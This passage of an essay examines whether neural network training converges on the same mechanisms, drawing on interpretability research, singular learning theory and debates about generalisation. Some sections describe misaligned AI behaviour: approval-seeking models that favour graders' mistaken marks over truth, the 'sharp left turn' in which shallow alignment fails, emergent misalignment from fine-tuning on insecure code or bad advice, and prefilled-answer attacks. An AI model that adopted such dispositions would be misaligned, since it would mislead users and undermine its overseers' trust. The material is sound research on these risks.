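This supports the argument from convergence, since anyone who had seen a few runs could have predicted the swap. But the measurements depended on knowing how the run ended. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. A developer midway through a run has to guess the finished mechanism from other runs, which works only if the runs converge.

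The change can also go backwards, and a network can lose the general rule it has learned if a developer changes the training data. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) calls this "ungrokking". When networks that had learned the general rule trained further on a smaller set of examples, their accuracy on held-back problems fell in many cases, often to nearly 0%.

These networks were trained on the same small table thousands of times, whereas a language model is trained on most of its text about once. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining* found grokking in large language models too, but it happened at different times for different groups of training examples. If so, there is no single moment after which a developer can assume the change is over.

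### Changes on a common timetable

Induction heads, the circuits that continue a repeated pattern, form at a similar point in many models. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and found that induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, which is 1% to 2% of the way through for large models. When they altered the architecture so that each attention head could mix in information from the previous token, which makes induction heads easier to form, the heads formed earlier. Induction heads also formed in one-layer models, which don't otherwise develop them.

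The models' ability to use earlier text then stayed about constant for the rest of training. Olsson and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the mechanism behind it stayed the same. Their evidence that induction heads cause the ability is much stronger for small models than for large ones, where it is mostly that the heads and the ability appear at about the same time.

Even this useful change made some predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is twice followed by "Dursley". After the change, the models did worse on the first "Mrs Potter" because they predicted "Dursley" again.

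Other changes also happen at similar points in training. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* found that the loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly, and that these jumps were surprisingly consistent across five runs. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports similar regularity across a much wider range of models. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, most features began to form around the same point in training, and more complex ones appeared later. These findings are good evidence that training follows a common course on ordinary text, but none of these studies tests whether models treat unfamiliar inputs alike.

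A network's loss can fall smoothly even when its abilities appear suddenly, because many small jumps at different times average out to a smooth curve. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such jumps in a model learning to add three-digit numbers. By grouping examples whose loss fell at the same time, they could distinguish the skills for the different digits of the answer. To find the skill of carrying a 1, they also had to split each example's loss according to the direction in which the weights were moving.

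### New parts, same algorithm

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights during training on 300 billion tokens. One task, which Sun and Toneva also used, was to complete a sentence in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives a drink to someone. The right next word is "Mary".

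The attention heads that performed particular tasks changed during training. In the model with 160 million weights, one head began copying the right name after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Another head supplied the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", until a head in a later layer took over towards the end of training. The model's performance hardly changed.

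To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the finished model completes the sentences. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies "Mary" or lowers the probability of "John". The researchers then measured how much of the performance depended on each step at earlier checkpoints. Once the circuit had formed, the shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They stayed steady even when individual heads changed roles, and larger models gave similar results.

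This is the best evidence that a language model's mechanism can last through a training run. It also means that a developer who monitors one head may lose track of a behaviour that hasn't changed. However, Tigges and colleagues traced the algorithm over time for only one simple task in one family of models, and they think it quite possible that the results would differ for harder tasks, which allow more solutions. They also didn't test any sentences on which a rival algorithm would give a different answer.

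### An ability that appears and fades

In-context learning is a network's ability to learn a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that a network can acquire this ability and then lose it. Each input consisted of eight labelled pictures of handwritten characters and a ninth for the network to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels instead.

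To see which it was doing, Singh and colleagues replaced the labels with 0s and 1s chosen at random for each input, which makes memorised labels useless. Accuracy on these inputs rose above chance (50%) and later declined, while the loss on the training data kept falling. They trained for up to 50 million steps. Earlier experiments had stopped after 500,000, before the ability peaked, so it had seemed permanent. Singh and colleagues describe the change as the opposite of grokking, since a more general solution gives way to a less general one. They saw no important difference between their two seeds.

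Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, traced the change in a two-layer transformer given only two labelled pictures per input. The final strategy was a hybrid in which the network could use the label it had memorised for a character only if that label appeared somewhere in the input.

A single test separates the two strategies. Suppose character X always had the label 24 in training and Y always had 25. The researchers swap the labels in the input and ask for the label of X:

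| Input | Copying from the examples | Hybrid strategy |
|---|---|---|
| X is 24, Y is 25 (as in training) | 24 | 24 |
| X is 25, Y is 24 (swapped) | 25 | 24 |

Early in training the network mostly followed the examples, and by the end it always gave the memorised label. This change reversed its answers to the swapped inputs, but both strategies gave the right answers to the training inputs.

Much of the circuit survived. The attention heads in the second layer did nearly the same thing before and after, while those in the first layer switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. To confirm this, the researchers put the second layer from the end of training into earlier checkpoints. The behaviour barely changed, except in the very earliest checkpoints. When they froze the first layer at some point in training, the behaviour stopped changing from then on. Someone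 who compared only the second layer would have concluded that the mechanism had stayed the same.

This swap is predictable, since the networks ended up with the hybrid even when the researchers had first partly trained them on other data. It resembles Hebbar and Hubinger's imaginary component E, which takes over in every run. But the outcome was different when one of the labelled pictures was identical to the picture in question, instead of another drawing of the same character. With this modest change in the data, the network kept copying from the examples, and so did a larger network with 12 layers.

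None of these networks was a large language model. Singh and colleagues suggest that ordinary language, with its many words and very uneven word frequencies, may delay the loss of in-context learning.

### Mode-hopping in large language models

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, looked for changes of this kind in much larger models. They used OLMo3 models with 7 and 32 billion weights and Apertus models with 8 and 70 billion. The developers of both publish their training data and intermediate checkpoints. According to a May 2026 blog post by Wen and colleagues, OLMo3 has hundreds of checkpoints and Apertus a little over forty, so OLMo3 gives the finer record. They used only checkpoints from the main stage of training, when the text comes in random order, so a deliberate change in the data can't explain the results.

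They wrote six kinds of test in which a tempting pattern and the actual task lead to different answers:

| Examples in the prompt | Test question | Answer from the pattern | Answer from the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with "positive" and "negative" swapped | A favourable review | Positive | Negative |
| Algebra problems that all have the answer 83 | A problem with the answer 16 | 83 | 16 |
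| Sums with the answers 1, 2, 3 | 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Obviously true and obviously false claims | Does a day on Mercury last longer than a year there? | No | Yes |
| None | A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| At least 90 facts about an unnamed historical figure | Who is your doctor? | No fixed wrong answer | The figure's real doctor |

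The third row is the "answer+1" test. The sums in the prompt are all correct, but they are ordered so that each answer is one higher than the last. A model can continue the count or do the subtraction. The full test has 32 sums in the prompt, so continuing the count gives 33.

The results for OLMo3 32B at three nearby checkpoints were:

| Training text so far | Accuracy on "answer+1" |
|---|---|
| 2.17 trillion tokens | 81% |
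| 2.19 trillion tokens | 0% |
| 2.21 trillion tokens | 81.7% |

At 2.19 trillion tokens the model scored 0% because it favoured the pattern over the right answer every time. The researchers compared the probabilities of the candidate answers, so a confused model choosing at random between the two would have scored about 50%. A developer who tested the model only at 2.17 and 2.21 trillion tokens would have seen no change.

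Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping, and they found it in both families of models and in all six kinds of test. For example, from 2 trillion tokens onwards, OLMo3 32B could name Adolf Hitler from facts about him roughly 90% of the time, but its accuracy on further questions about him swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. The researchers asked only five of these further questions, 200 times each, so a change on one or two of them could shift the score a lot.

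Meanwhile, the training loss and the scores on ten ordinary question sets stayed steady. A change of mechanism would look like this from outside. Both ways of answering are useful in training, because continuing a pattern is often right in ordinary text, as in a numbered list.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

The hops also appeared when Wen and colleagues plotted the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. They checked this because accuracy can jump even when a model has changed little, if it slightly favours the right answer at one checkpoint and slightly favours the wrong one at the next.

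Another possibility is that the weights jitter from step to step, so that each checkpoint captures the model at a random moment. The researchers trained checkpoints of OLMo3 32B for one more step on random text. The probabilities barely moved, even when the step was very large. This rules out jitter over a single step, but not slower swings between checkpoints. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints, which should smooth out such swings, reduced the hops but didn't remove them.

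Larger models solved the task more often, but on harder tasks they also switch back and forth between following the pattern and solving the task. On a letter-counting test, OLMo3 32B switched in this way during training, while the 7B model scored close to 0% throughout. So a small model may look stable only because it never gets beyond the pattern.

The same checkpoint often solved the task on one set of questions and followed the pattern on another, so a model doesn't switch between modes as a whole. Across checkpoints, results on two sets of film reviews with swapped labels had a correlation of only 0.43, and the correlation between judging sentiment and sorting texts by topic was below 0.1. Correlations were strong between reworded versions of the same questions, so the switches are unlikely to be random noise. Correlations were also higher in larger models. Still, a developer can't infer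 from one such test how the model will handle the others.

Finally, Wen and colleagues tried to steer the hops. From the original run, they knew which stretches of training text had been followed by better or worse results on "answer+1". They continued training one checkpoint of OLMo3 32B on three selections of text. With randomly chosen text, the model kept hopping. With text from stretches that had favoured the pattern, it settled on the pattern, and likewise for the task. This was a small experiment with a single test, but it is the best evidence that recent training data influence which mode a model is in.

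### Recurring modes or hidden swaps

Mode-hopping partly fits the argument from convergence. OLMo3 32B returned to almost exactly its earlier score rather than moving to a new way of answering with each hop, and the researchers could push it in either direction by choosing the data. If a network only ever moves between a few known modes, a developer can test each of them in advance.

But the tests understate the number of modes. Most compare an answer from the pattern with an answer from the task, so they can't reveal a third mechanism, or two mechanisms that both do the subtraction. Because the correlations are low, one score can also recover without the model as a whole returning to an earlier state. Twenty independent tests with two modes each would allow more than a million combinations.

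The evidence for hidden swaps is stronger. The model's behaviour on unfamiliar prompts reversed within 20 billion tokens, about 1% of its training up to then, with no warning in the loss or the standard scores. Tigges and colleagues' steadier results are consistent with this, because their sentences contain no misleading pattern and so are more like the ordinary questions on which OLMo3 was also steady.

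The differences between checkpoints can also affect later training. Wen and colleagues picked one OLMo3 32B checkpoint that did well on their tests, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that did badly, at 4.9 trillion, and gave both the same further training. Training in mathematics raised the earlier checkpoint's score on a set of hard science questions to 36.3%, compared with 29.8% for the later one. After general training that included some safety examples, the earlier checkpoint scored 53% and the later one 21% for resistance to attacks in which someone writes the first words of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the one from the end of the main stage. The comparison covers only a few checkpoints, so it can't establish how reliably the tests predict such differences.

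Another experiment tests a model's dispositions more directly. Training a model on computer code with security holes can make it give harmful advice on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. When Wen and colleagues gave this training to successive checkpoints, it made some more likely to choose harmful answers and others slightly less likely, so the direction of the effect can depend on when the training begins.

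These hops may not be arbitrary, because the data seem to influence them. That may be little help to a developer, who can't tell which mode a random stretch of text will favour without testing the result. If recent text decides the mode, two runs that receive the same text in a different order should hop at different times, and may end in different modes. Wen and colleagues couldn't test this, because they followed only one run of each model. Their four random seeds changed the examples in the prompts, not the training.

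### What the behaviour leaves open

Nanda and colleagues and Singh and colleagues looked inside their networks and identified the parts that changed, while Wen and colleagues inferred the change from answers alone. In their May post, Wen and colleagues described the modes as "distinct algorithms implemented by distinct circuits", but in the September version they refer more cautiously to different computations. They suggest the change happens because general circuits compete with shallow ones for limited room in the network, but they did not observe this competition.

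A model could also hop without gaining or losing a circuit. Suppose it always contains one circuit that continues the count and another that subtracts, and the final layer's score for the right answer exceeds its score for the pattern by $d$. If no other answer is likely, the difference between the two probabilities is

$$P(\text{right})-P(\text{pattern})=\frac{e^{d}-1}{e^{d}+1}.$$

When $d$ falls from 0.1 to −0.1, the preferred answer changes but the difference moves only from 0.05 to −0.05. Hops this small would have almost vanished when the researchers plotted probabilities instead of accuracy. But if $d$ falls from 1 to −1, the difference moves from 0.46 to −0.46, so a moderate shift in the relative strength of two permanent circuits could look like a sudden change of algorithm. Singh and colleagues' small transformer did contain both of its strategies for a long period while the balance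 between them shifted.

Which account is right matters for predicting the next hop and for deciding whether a developer could prevent it by strengthening an existing circuit, though it makes no difference to the answers a user gets at 2.19 trillion tokens. Singh and colleagues' method could help settle the question. Swapping layers between the checkpoints at 2.17 and 2.19 trillion tokens would show where in the network the change lies. Tracing the circuits at 2.17 and 2.21 trillion would then show whether the model returned to its earlier way of subtracting or learned a different one that gives the same answers.

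## Asking what makes training prefer one mechanism

Watching a network switch from one mechanism to another doesn't show why training favoured the new one. If a known pressure caused the change, a developer could work out in advance which mechanism the network would adopt, and perhaps how it would treat inputs it had never seen. The pressures researchers have proposed do predict some changes, but most act only through the training data, so they do little to constrain how the network treats inputs that the data leave out.

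### Many tasks, large models and simple solutions

Huh and colleagues first argue that each task a network has to do rules out the representations that can't support it, so few remain that can support many tasks at once. Predicting text counts as many tasks, because the next word may depend on grammar, arithmetic or geography.

The circles and squares show the limits of this pressure. Training on only red circles and blue squares does not determine the labels for blue circles and red squares, so four rules fit the data. One labelled blue circle cuts the four rules to two, and one labelled red square cuts the two to one. Without those examples, a thousand more tasks on red circles and blue squares would leave all four. Adding tasks therefore determines the answer to an unfamiliar input only if some task includes similar inputs, or if the network reuses a mechanism it needed for another task.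 It may not do so, since a network that can name shapes for one task can still sort by colour in another.

The next pressure Huh and colleagues propose is network size. If there is a best representation, small networks may be unable to express it and may learn different approximations, while larger ones get closer to it and so to one another. But "best" here means best on the training distribution, where the colour rule and the shape rule do equally well, and a large network can express both.

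*An Information-Geometric View of the Platonic Hypothesis* proves a version of this for an idealised learner. With enough data, sufficiently expressive models all learn the function that best fits the data's distribution, and their representations align. Models that differ in how well they can approximate that function learn distinct representations, and more data makes those representations differ more. A developer who uses small models to predict what a large one will learn should therefore expect to be wrong wherever the small models can't express the large one's solution.

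The third pressure is towards simplicity. Networks tend towards simple solutions, partly because developers add penalties such as weight decay. Huh and colleagues argue that the tendency exists even without penalties and grows with the size of the network. It can favour one rule over another when both agree on every training example, so it is the only one of the three pressures that affects responses to inputs with no coverage at all. In the one-unit network, weight decay determined the response to an input that never occurred.

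The simplest rule for a network may not be the intended one, as Scimeca and colleagues' experiment showed with colour. It is also unclear how to measure simplicity in a way that helps with forecasting, since simplicity measures failed to predict how Wen and colleagues' checkpoints would generalise.

Huh and colleagues also propose an endpoint for convergence. They imagine a world of separate events, and a network that learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs picked at random. Multiplying the network's activations for observations $a$ and $b$ unit by unit and adding up then gives, apart from a constant,

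$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

This compares how often the two occur together with how often they would by chance. If each picture and each sentence corresponds to exactly one event, a vision network and a language model end up with the same table of these numbers. Real pictures and sentences lose information, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge, so the proof covers only the ideal case. Even then, the table records only what occurs in the data, and the formula is undefined for anything that never occurs. The essay *an ontology of representations limits of universality* objects on similar grounds that models converge on the statistics of the human-scale world, as human instruments and theories record it, and not on reality itself.

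### The price of complexity

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, makes the preference for simplicity exact for Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner never settles on one set of weights. It starts with a prior, which gives every possible setting some probability, and then shifts probability towards the settings that predict the data well. A "solution" is a whole region of similar settings, and its share of the probability is proportional to $e^{-F}$, where the free energy $F$ is approximately

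$$F = nL + \lambda \log n.$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples, $L$ is the solution's average loss on them, and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. The preferred solution is the one with the lowest $F$.

The value of $\lambda$ depends on how much the weights can vary without raising the loss much. The settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the solution's lowest loss form a region, and halving $\varepsilon$ divides its volume by about $2^{\lambda}$. With a single weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, the region has width $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so halving $\varepsilon$ divides the width by $\sqrt 2$ and $\lambda$ is 1/2. A loss of $w^4$ is flatter at the bottom, and its $\lambda$ is 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$, so a solution can use millions of weights and still count as simple.

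Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.100 and $\lambda = 50$, and solution B has a loss of 0.099 and $\lambda = 500$. With the natural logarithm:

| Samples | $F$ for A | $F$ for B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100,691 | 105,908 | A |
| 7.1 million | 710,789 | 710,788 | nearly tied |
| 10 million | 1,000,806 | 998,059 | B |

B overtakes A when its reduction in loss, $0.001n$, exceeds its added complexity penalty, $450 \log n$. That happens when $n/\log n$ reaches 450,000, at about 7.1 million samples. The change is abrupt because another 11,000 samples are enough to give B a lead of 10 in $F$, which means odds of about 22,000 to 1. The odds shift from 22,000 to 1 in favor of A to 22,000 to 1 in favor of B while the amount of data grows by 0.3%, and the learner's loss falls only from 0.100 to 0.099.

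Such a swap isn't arbitrary, since anyone who knew the four numbers could have predicted it. But they would have needed $\lambda$ for B before the learner reached B, which in practice means first finding B in another run. The formula also doesn't include off-distribution behaviour, so B takes over at 7.1 million samples whether A sorts by shape and B by colour or the reverse.

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use the formula to argue that training can favour a simpler, slightly less accurate solution while $n$ is too small, even if the intended behaviour alone has the lowest possible loss. So a developer may get a simplified version of what they asked for even when the data leave no ambiguity about it.

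### Ties in loss

When two solutions have the same loss, the terms in $L$ cancel and their relative probability depends on complexity. A solution whose $\lambda$ is lower by 1 is about $n$ times as probable.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) studied such a tie in transformers that classify strings of brackets. One rule accepts a string if every bracket closes properly, and the other accepts it if there are as many opening as closing brackets. Both fit the training data perfectly, but only the second accepts ")(". Wang and Murfet estimated how each training string affected the $\lambda$ of each rule, then reweighted the strings to make the unwanted rule more complex. When they retrained the networks, the share that learned each rule shifted as intended. The most influential strings were those that almost satisfied one of the two rules.

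This is useful for developers, who may be able to influence a network's off-distribution behaviour through examples on which the rival rules agree. For the same reason, a change to the mix of training data could lead a network to learn a different rule, even if the rules agree on every added example.

When $\lambda$ is equal too, the formula can't distinguish between solutions. In the one-unit network, every solution has $\lambda = 1/2$, whatever the value of $c$, the weight on the input that is always 0 in training. Only the prior favours some values of $c$ over others. A bell-shaped prior centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1, makes values near 0.5 about 6.5 times as probable as values near −2. That ratio stays the same however many samples there are, because none of them gives any evidence about $c$.

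### Where gradient descent parts from the theory

Developers train large networks by gradient descent, not Bayesian learning. Gradient descent starts from one setting of the weights and moves step by step, so it can miss a better solution that lies elsewhere. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) studies how attention heads that copy information emerge, using a Bayesian theory in which learning can't get stuck. The theory agreed with trained networks, but only because the researchers had filtered out the runs that got stuck in poorer solutions, which a developer with a single run can't do.

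Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment supports the same conclusion. With a million samples, even a difference of 1 in $\lambda$ would favor the simpler rule by about a million to one, so a Bayesian learner would nearly always pick it. But their trained networks split between the two rules. Unless the two values of $\lambda$ were almost equal, something besides complexity decided the outcome in many runs.

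Another difficulty is that $n$ counts samples in the formula, while training increases the number of steps. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe the hypothesis that a network after more steps behaves like a Bayesian learner with more samples, but nobody knows how to convert one number into the other. The figure of 7.1 million therefore can't be converted into a number of training steps. The formula is also accurate only when there are many samples, because it leaves out smaller terms. Both $L$ and $\lambda$ depend on the data, which keep changing in reinforcement learning.

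There is some evidence that gradient descent still behaves as the theory predicts. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite work by Carroll and others on transformers that learn to fit a linear formula to examples in their input. Training first brought the networks close to a general solution with a low estimated $\lambda$, and later to a less general, memorised one with a higher $\lambda$. A and B appear in the same order in the worked case.

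*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports a related pattern in reinforcement learning, where abrupt improvements went with rapid rises in the estimated $\lambda$. It adds that researchers have verified the trade-off only for Bayesian learning in small models, and that the link to ordinary training is a conjecture. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) describes the evidence that gradient descent finds low-$\lambda$ solutions as growing but empirical. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey of problems for mathematicians, treats the question as open. The formula offers an explanation of how a predictable swap could happen, but it cannot yet be used to predict one in a large model.

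### Seven tasks on one map

The claim that many tasks narrow the choice of representation is easier to test directly. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers to answer questions about 5,075 real cities. The models received code numbers for the cities but never their coordinates. The seven tasks covered distances, angles, compass directions, the areas and perimeters of shapes with cities at their corners, whether a city lies inside a shape, and whether two lines between cities cross.

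Models trained on a single task represented the same world in very different ways. Training on distances arranged the cities in threads, training on angles spread them over a surface like a map, and training on compass directions broke them into fragments. Even models trained on the same task from different seeds could have substantially different representations, as measured by CKA. All these models answered their own task's questions accurately, except on the crossing task, which no model learned alone, so many representations worked about equally well for a single task.

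Adding a second task removed much of that freedom. Models trained on two tasks resembled one another far more, even when they had no task in common, and the random seed made less difference. In the later layers, the average CKA between models with no shared tasks levelled off at about 0.85 when each was trained on two or three tasks. All the models had the same architecture, so differences in width can't explain the rise. This is the best controlled evidence that training on more tasks pushes models towards similar representations. Each model's representation also took shape in roughly the first 15% of training and then barely changed, although accuracy kept improving, which supports the argument from convergence.

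Park then placed 100 invented cities, called Atlantis, in the Atlantic Ocean and trained a model that already knew all seven tasks on examples that included them. After training on examples about angles, the model could also use Atlantis in most other tasks, but after training on examples about distances, it could use Atlantis only for distances. Training on distances together with another task worked less well than training on the better of the two alone. A formula that read the coordinates of ordinary cities from the model's activations misplaced Atlantis by nearly ten times as much after training that included distances as after training that didn't.

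The location wasn't the cause, because a model that had Atlantis in its data from the start placed it as accurately as any other city. Whether the same facts ended up on the shared map therefore depended on when training introduced them and through which task. Convergence during the original training didn't guarantee how further training would use the result. Park notes that the models were small and shared one architecture, and that the study doesn't explain what makes distances different.

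### Natural or merely convergent

Whether the pressures extend to unfamiliar inputs depends partly on where shared concepts come from. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, they come from the world. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay critical of the idea, summarises it as the claim that there are compact summaries, useful for prediction, that a wide variety of minds and machines should converge on. The standard example is the temperature of a gas. Nobody can track every molecule, but temperature captures most of what matters at a distance, so any capable learner should discover it. If honesty or shape were natural in this sense, there would be reason to expect a network to keep using the concept on inputs far from its training data.

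A 2026 essay, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, makes the more modest claim that networks converge on a concept when they share data, architecture and training pressures, and may not converge when any of these changes. The essay draws an analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both need to swim fast, but the resemblance also depends on both having a spine. Squid, which have no spine, look quite different. Barez and colleagues likewise report that how much networks converge depends on model size, architecture and data.

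The essay's main case is work by Fort and others on image classifiers. Ordinary classifiers agree with people about natural photographs, but a change too faint for a person to notice can make one label an apple a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to give consistent answers when given each picture at several resolutions at once. The changes that fooled these classifiers made sense to people. For example, one attack got a cloud classified as a mountain by adding a dark outline and leaving the white parts as snow. The humanlike concept emerged only under that extra constraint, and ordinary photographs would not have revealed the difference between the two kinds of classifier.

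One commenter doubted that the two hypotheses differ. The commenter argued that the pressures that matter are to predict well and to use little time and memory, and that nearly every learner faces them. That may be true of concepts like temperature. But Fort's classifiers all had to predict well, and their concepts became humanlike only under a further constraint.

Shared architecture can also produce similarity without learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* found that language models with random weights were more alike than trained ones. Some of that similarity may only reflect similar inputs, as in Cui and colleagues' scrambled networks. Either way, the similarity is not evidence that the world forces every learner to form the same concept.

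Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, uses mathematics to study when behaviour determines internal structure. He treats a network's model of the world as a machine with hidden states that takes in actions and gives probabilities for what happens next. A machine with two states can print 0, 1, 0, 1 for ever, and so can one with four, but merging the duplicate states of the larger machine gives the smaller one. If all machines with the same behaviour could be reduced to the same smallest machine, networks that behaved alike and had no redundant states would also be alike inside.

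Cifuentes proves that, under some further conditions, small differences in behaviour lead to only small differences between the smallest versions of two restricted kinds of machine. In one kind, the states are vectors and each step transforms them linearly. In the other, the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. The result fails for unrestricted machines, since two with identical behaviour can have structures that are far apart. The positive results also assume that the machines behave almost alike under every sequence of actions, so they assume the off-distribution agreement that the argument from convergence needs to establish.

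### When the pressures decide and when they leave a tie

The pressures are most reliable when the training data include inputs on which the rival rules disagree. The free-energy formula gives a rough estimate of how many such inputs are needed. Suppose the shape rule's $\lambda$ is 10 higher than the colour rule's, and each blue circle in the data adds 1 more to the colour rule's loss than to the shape rule's. With a million pictures, $10 \log n$ is about 138, so the shape rule has the lower free energy once there are more than about 138 blue circles. If the difference in $\lambda$ is 450, it takes about 6,200. So a few such examples may not be enough, even if they are all labelled correctly.

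If no such examples exist, training can still settle on the same rule in every run, as it did with colour, because that rule is much simpler for that architecture and training can reach it from almost any starting point.

Training does not favour either of two mechanisms when they give the same outputs throughout the training data and are about equally simple, or when gradient descent stops at whichever it reaches first. The starting weights and the order of the data then determine which mechanism the network learns, as they did for the BERT copies that McCoy and colleagues trained. Using a larger model or more data of the same kind need not change this, because neither change necessarily favours one mechanism over the other.

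Any result also holds only for the conditions that produced it. A small change to attention switched Zhong and colleagues' networks between the clock and pizza algorithms, and the training that placed Atlantis outside the network's map used only true facts about the same world.

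## Applying the evidence to goals and values

Ordinary text contains many examples that separate correct answers from incorrect ones for most facts about the world. Such examples may be scarce for goals and values, so even if networks come to represent the world similarly, their dispositions could still differ.

### Why beliefs and goals might differ

Suppose one model has learned that water boils at 100 °C at sea level and another that it boils at 80 °C. The second model will be worse at predicting recipes, chemistry lessons and engine manuals, so training will move it towards the right figure, whatever its random seed.

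A truthful model and one that seeks its graders' approval have different goals, but both need to know the facts. Their answers differ only when the graders are mistaken. In those cases the approval-seeking answer gets the higher mark, so those examples train the model to seek approval rather than tell the truth.

This asymmetry between beliefs and goals is a matter of degree, since training barely corrects a wrong belief about something that rarely appears in the data. Text also contains many judgements about right and wrong, and a model that predicts them badly has a higher loss. But a model can predict what an honest person would say without being disposed to say it. Even if every capable network learned the same concept of honesty, as the natural abstraction hypothesis suggests, the networks would have converged in what they know, and could still differ in how honest they are disposed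 to be.

Developers try to supply the disposition afterwards. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that most of the methods developers use, such as fine-tuning (further training) on chosen examples and learning from human ratings, work by changing the training data. These methods influence a model's goals only indirectly, and more than one set of goals may still fit the new data.

### The sharp left turn

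Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argued in 2022 that "reality hits back" against wrong beliefs but not against a goal that fits the tested cases and fails elsewhere. He concluded that capabilities generalise further than alignment, meaning that a model's skills will carry over to new situations better than its tendency to do what its developers intended. His colleague Nate Soares called the expected result a "sharp left turn", in which an AI suddenly becomes competent in fields far from its training and its good behaviour turns out to have been shallow. Both cited human evolution as evidence. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but did so through drives such as hunger and sexual desire, and people who understood this later invented contraception.

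In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes reviews the debate and rejects evolution as a close analogy. He imagines a designer who gave humans drives that suited Africa 100,000 years ago. The designer returns to find ice cream, video games and weight-loss drugs, which all came from the original drives or from people's efforts to change them. On this account, a learner that produces ideas, keeps the good ones and builds on them will continue to create choices that its training never included. It can still use experiments to find out which of its ideas are true, but has no similar way to find out which outcomes are good.

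Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope have argued the opposite, that alignment generalises at least as far as capabilities, because it is usually easier to know what you want than how to get it. Byrnes gives the example that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. People can therefore give a model preferences about things that nobody can do yet, and a model that is unsure can ask. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace also dispute the lesson from evolution, noting that most people still want some children and that humanity has not died out.

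Byrnes traces much of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. If people stay involved at every step, they can clarify what they want after each discovery. If an AI works alone for a long time, its motives have to survive many changes in its ideas and options, and Byrnes is mostly pessimistic that they will.

The plague example shows that once a model has a preference, it can cover cases far beyond training. It doesn't show that training will produce that preference rather than a similar one, such as an aversion to anything the graders would notice. If models from ten training runs all refused to help with a plague, either preference could explain the refusals.

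### Fine-tunings that end up alike

The clearest evidence that dispositions can converge comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training models on insecure code, and Turner and colleagues then produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports.

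In 2025, Soligo and colleagues looked for a common cause inside such models. They took the average difference between activations during misaligned and aligned answers as a "misalignment direction". Li, Dai and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that directions from models fine-tuned on different data mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. In a second paper, Soligo and colleagues argued that broad misalignment is easier to produce and more stable than narrow misalignment, possibly because a model needs a smaller change to give bad advice about everything than to give bad advice only about medicine.

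Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether the same parts of each model produce the shared direction. They fine-tuned three copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on the medical, financial and sports data. For each fine-tuned model, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each head moved the original model's activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Three random lists of five heads would almost never share even one.

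They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output:

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly contribute to the behaviour, though the test used only nine prompts and much of the medical model's misalignment remained. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between the models. All three models started from the same weights, which may be why they have these heads in common. The result is therefore good evidence about further training of a given model, which many developers do, but it can't show that models trained separately from scratch would use matching parts.

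*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule and found no meaningfully different solution, which is further evidence that the outcome isn't arbitrary. In most cases, misalignment increased as the loss on the training data fell.

### Where the shared direction fails

The medical, financial and sports data share a format, in which a user asks for advice and the assistant gives it. Li, Dai and colleagues changed the format of training data while keeping the content the same, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice. This change alone reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

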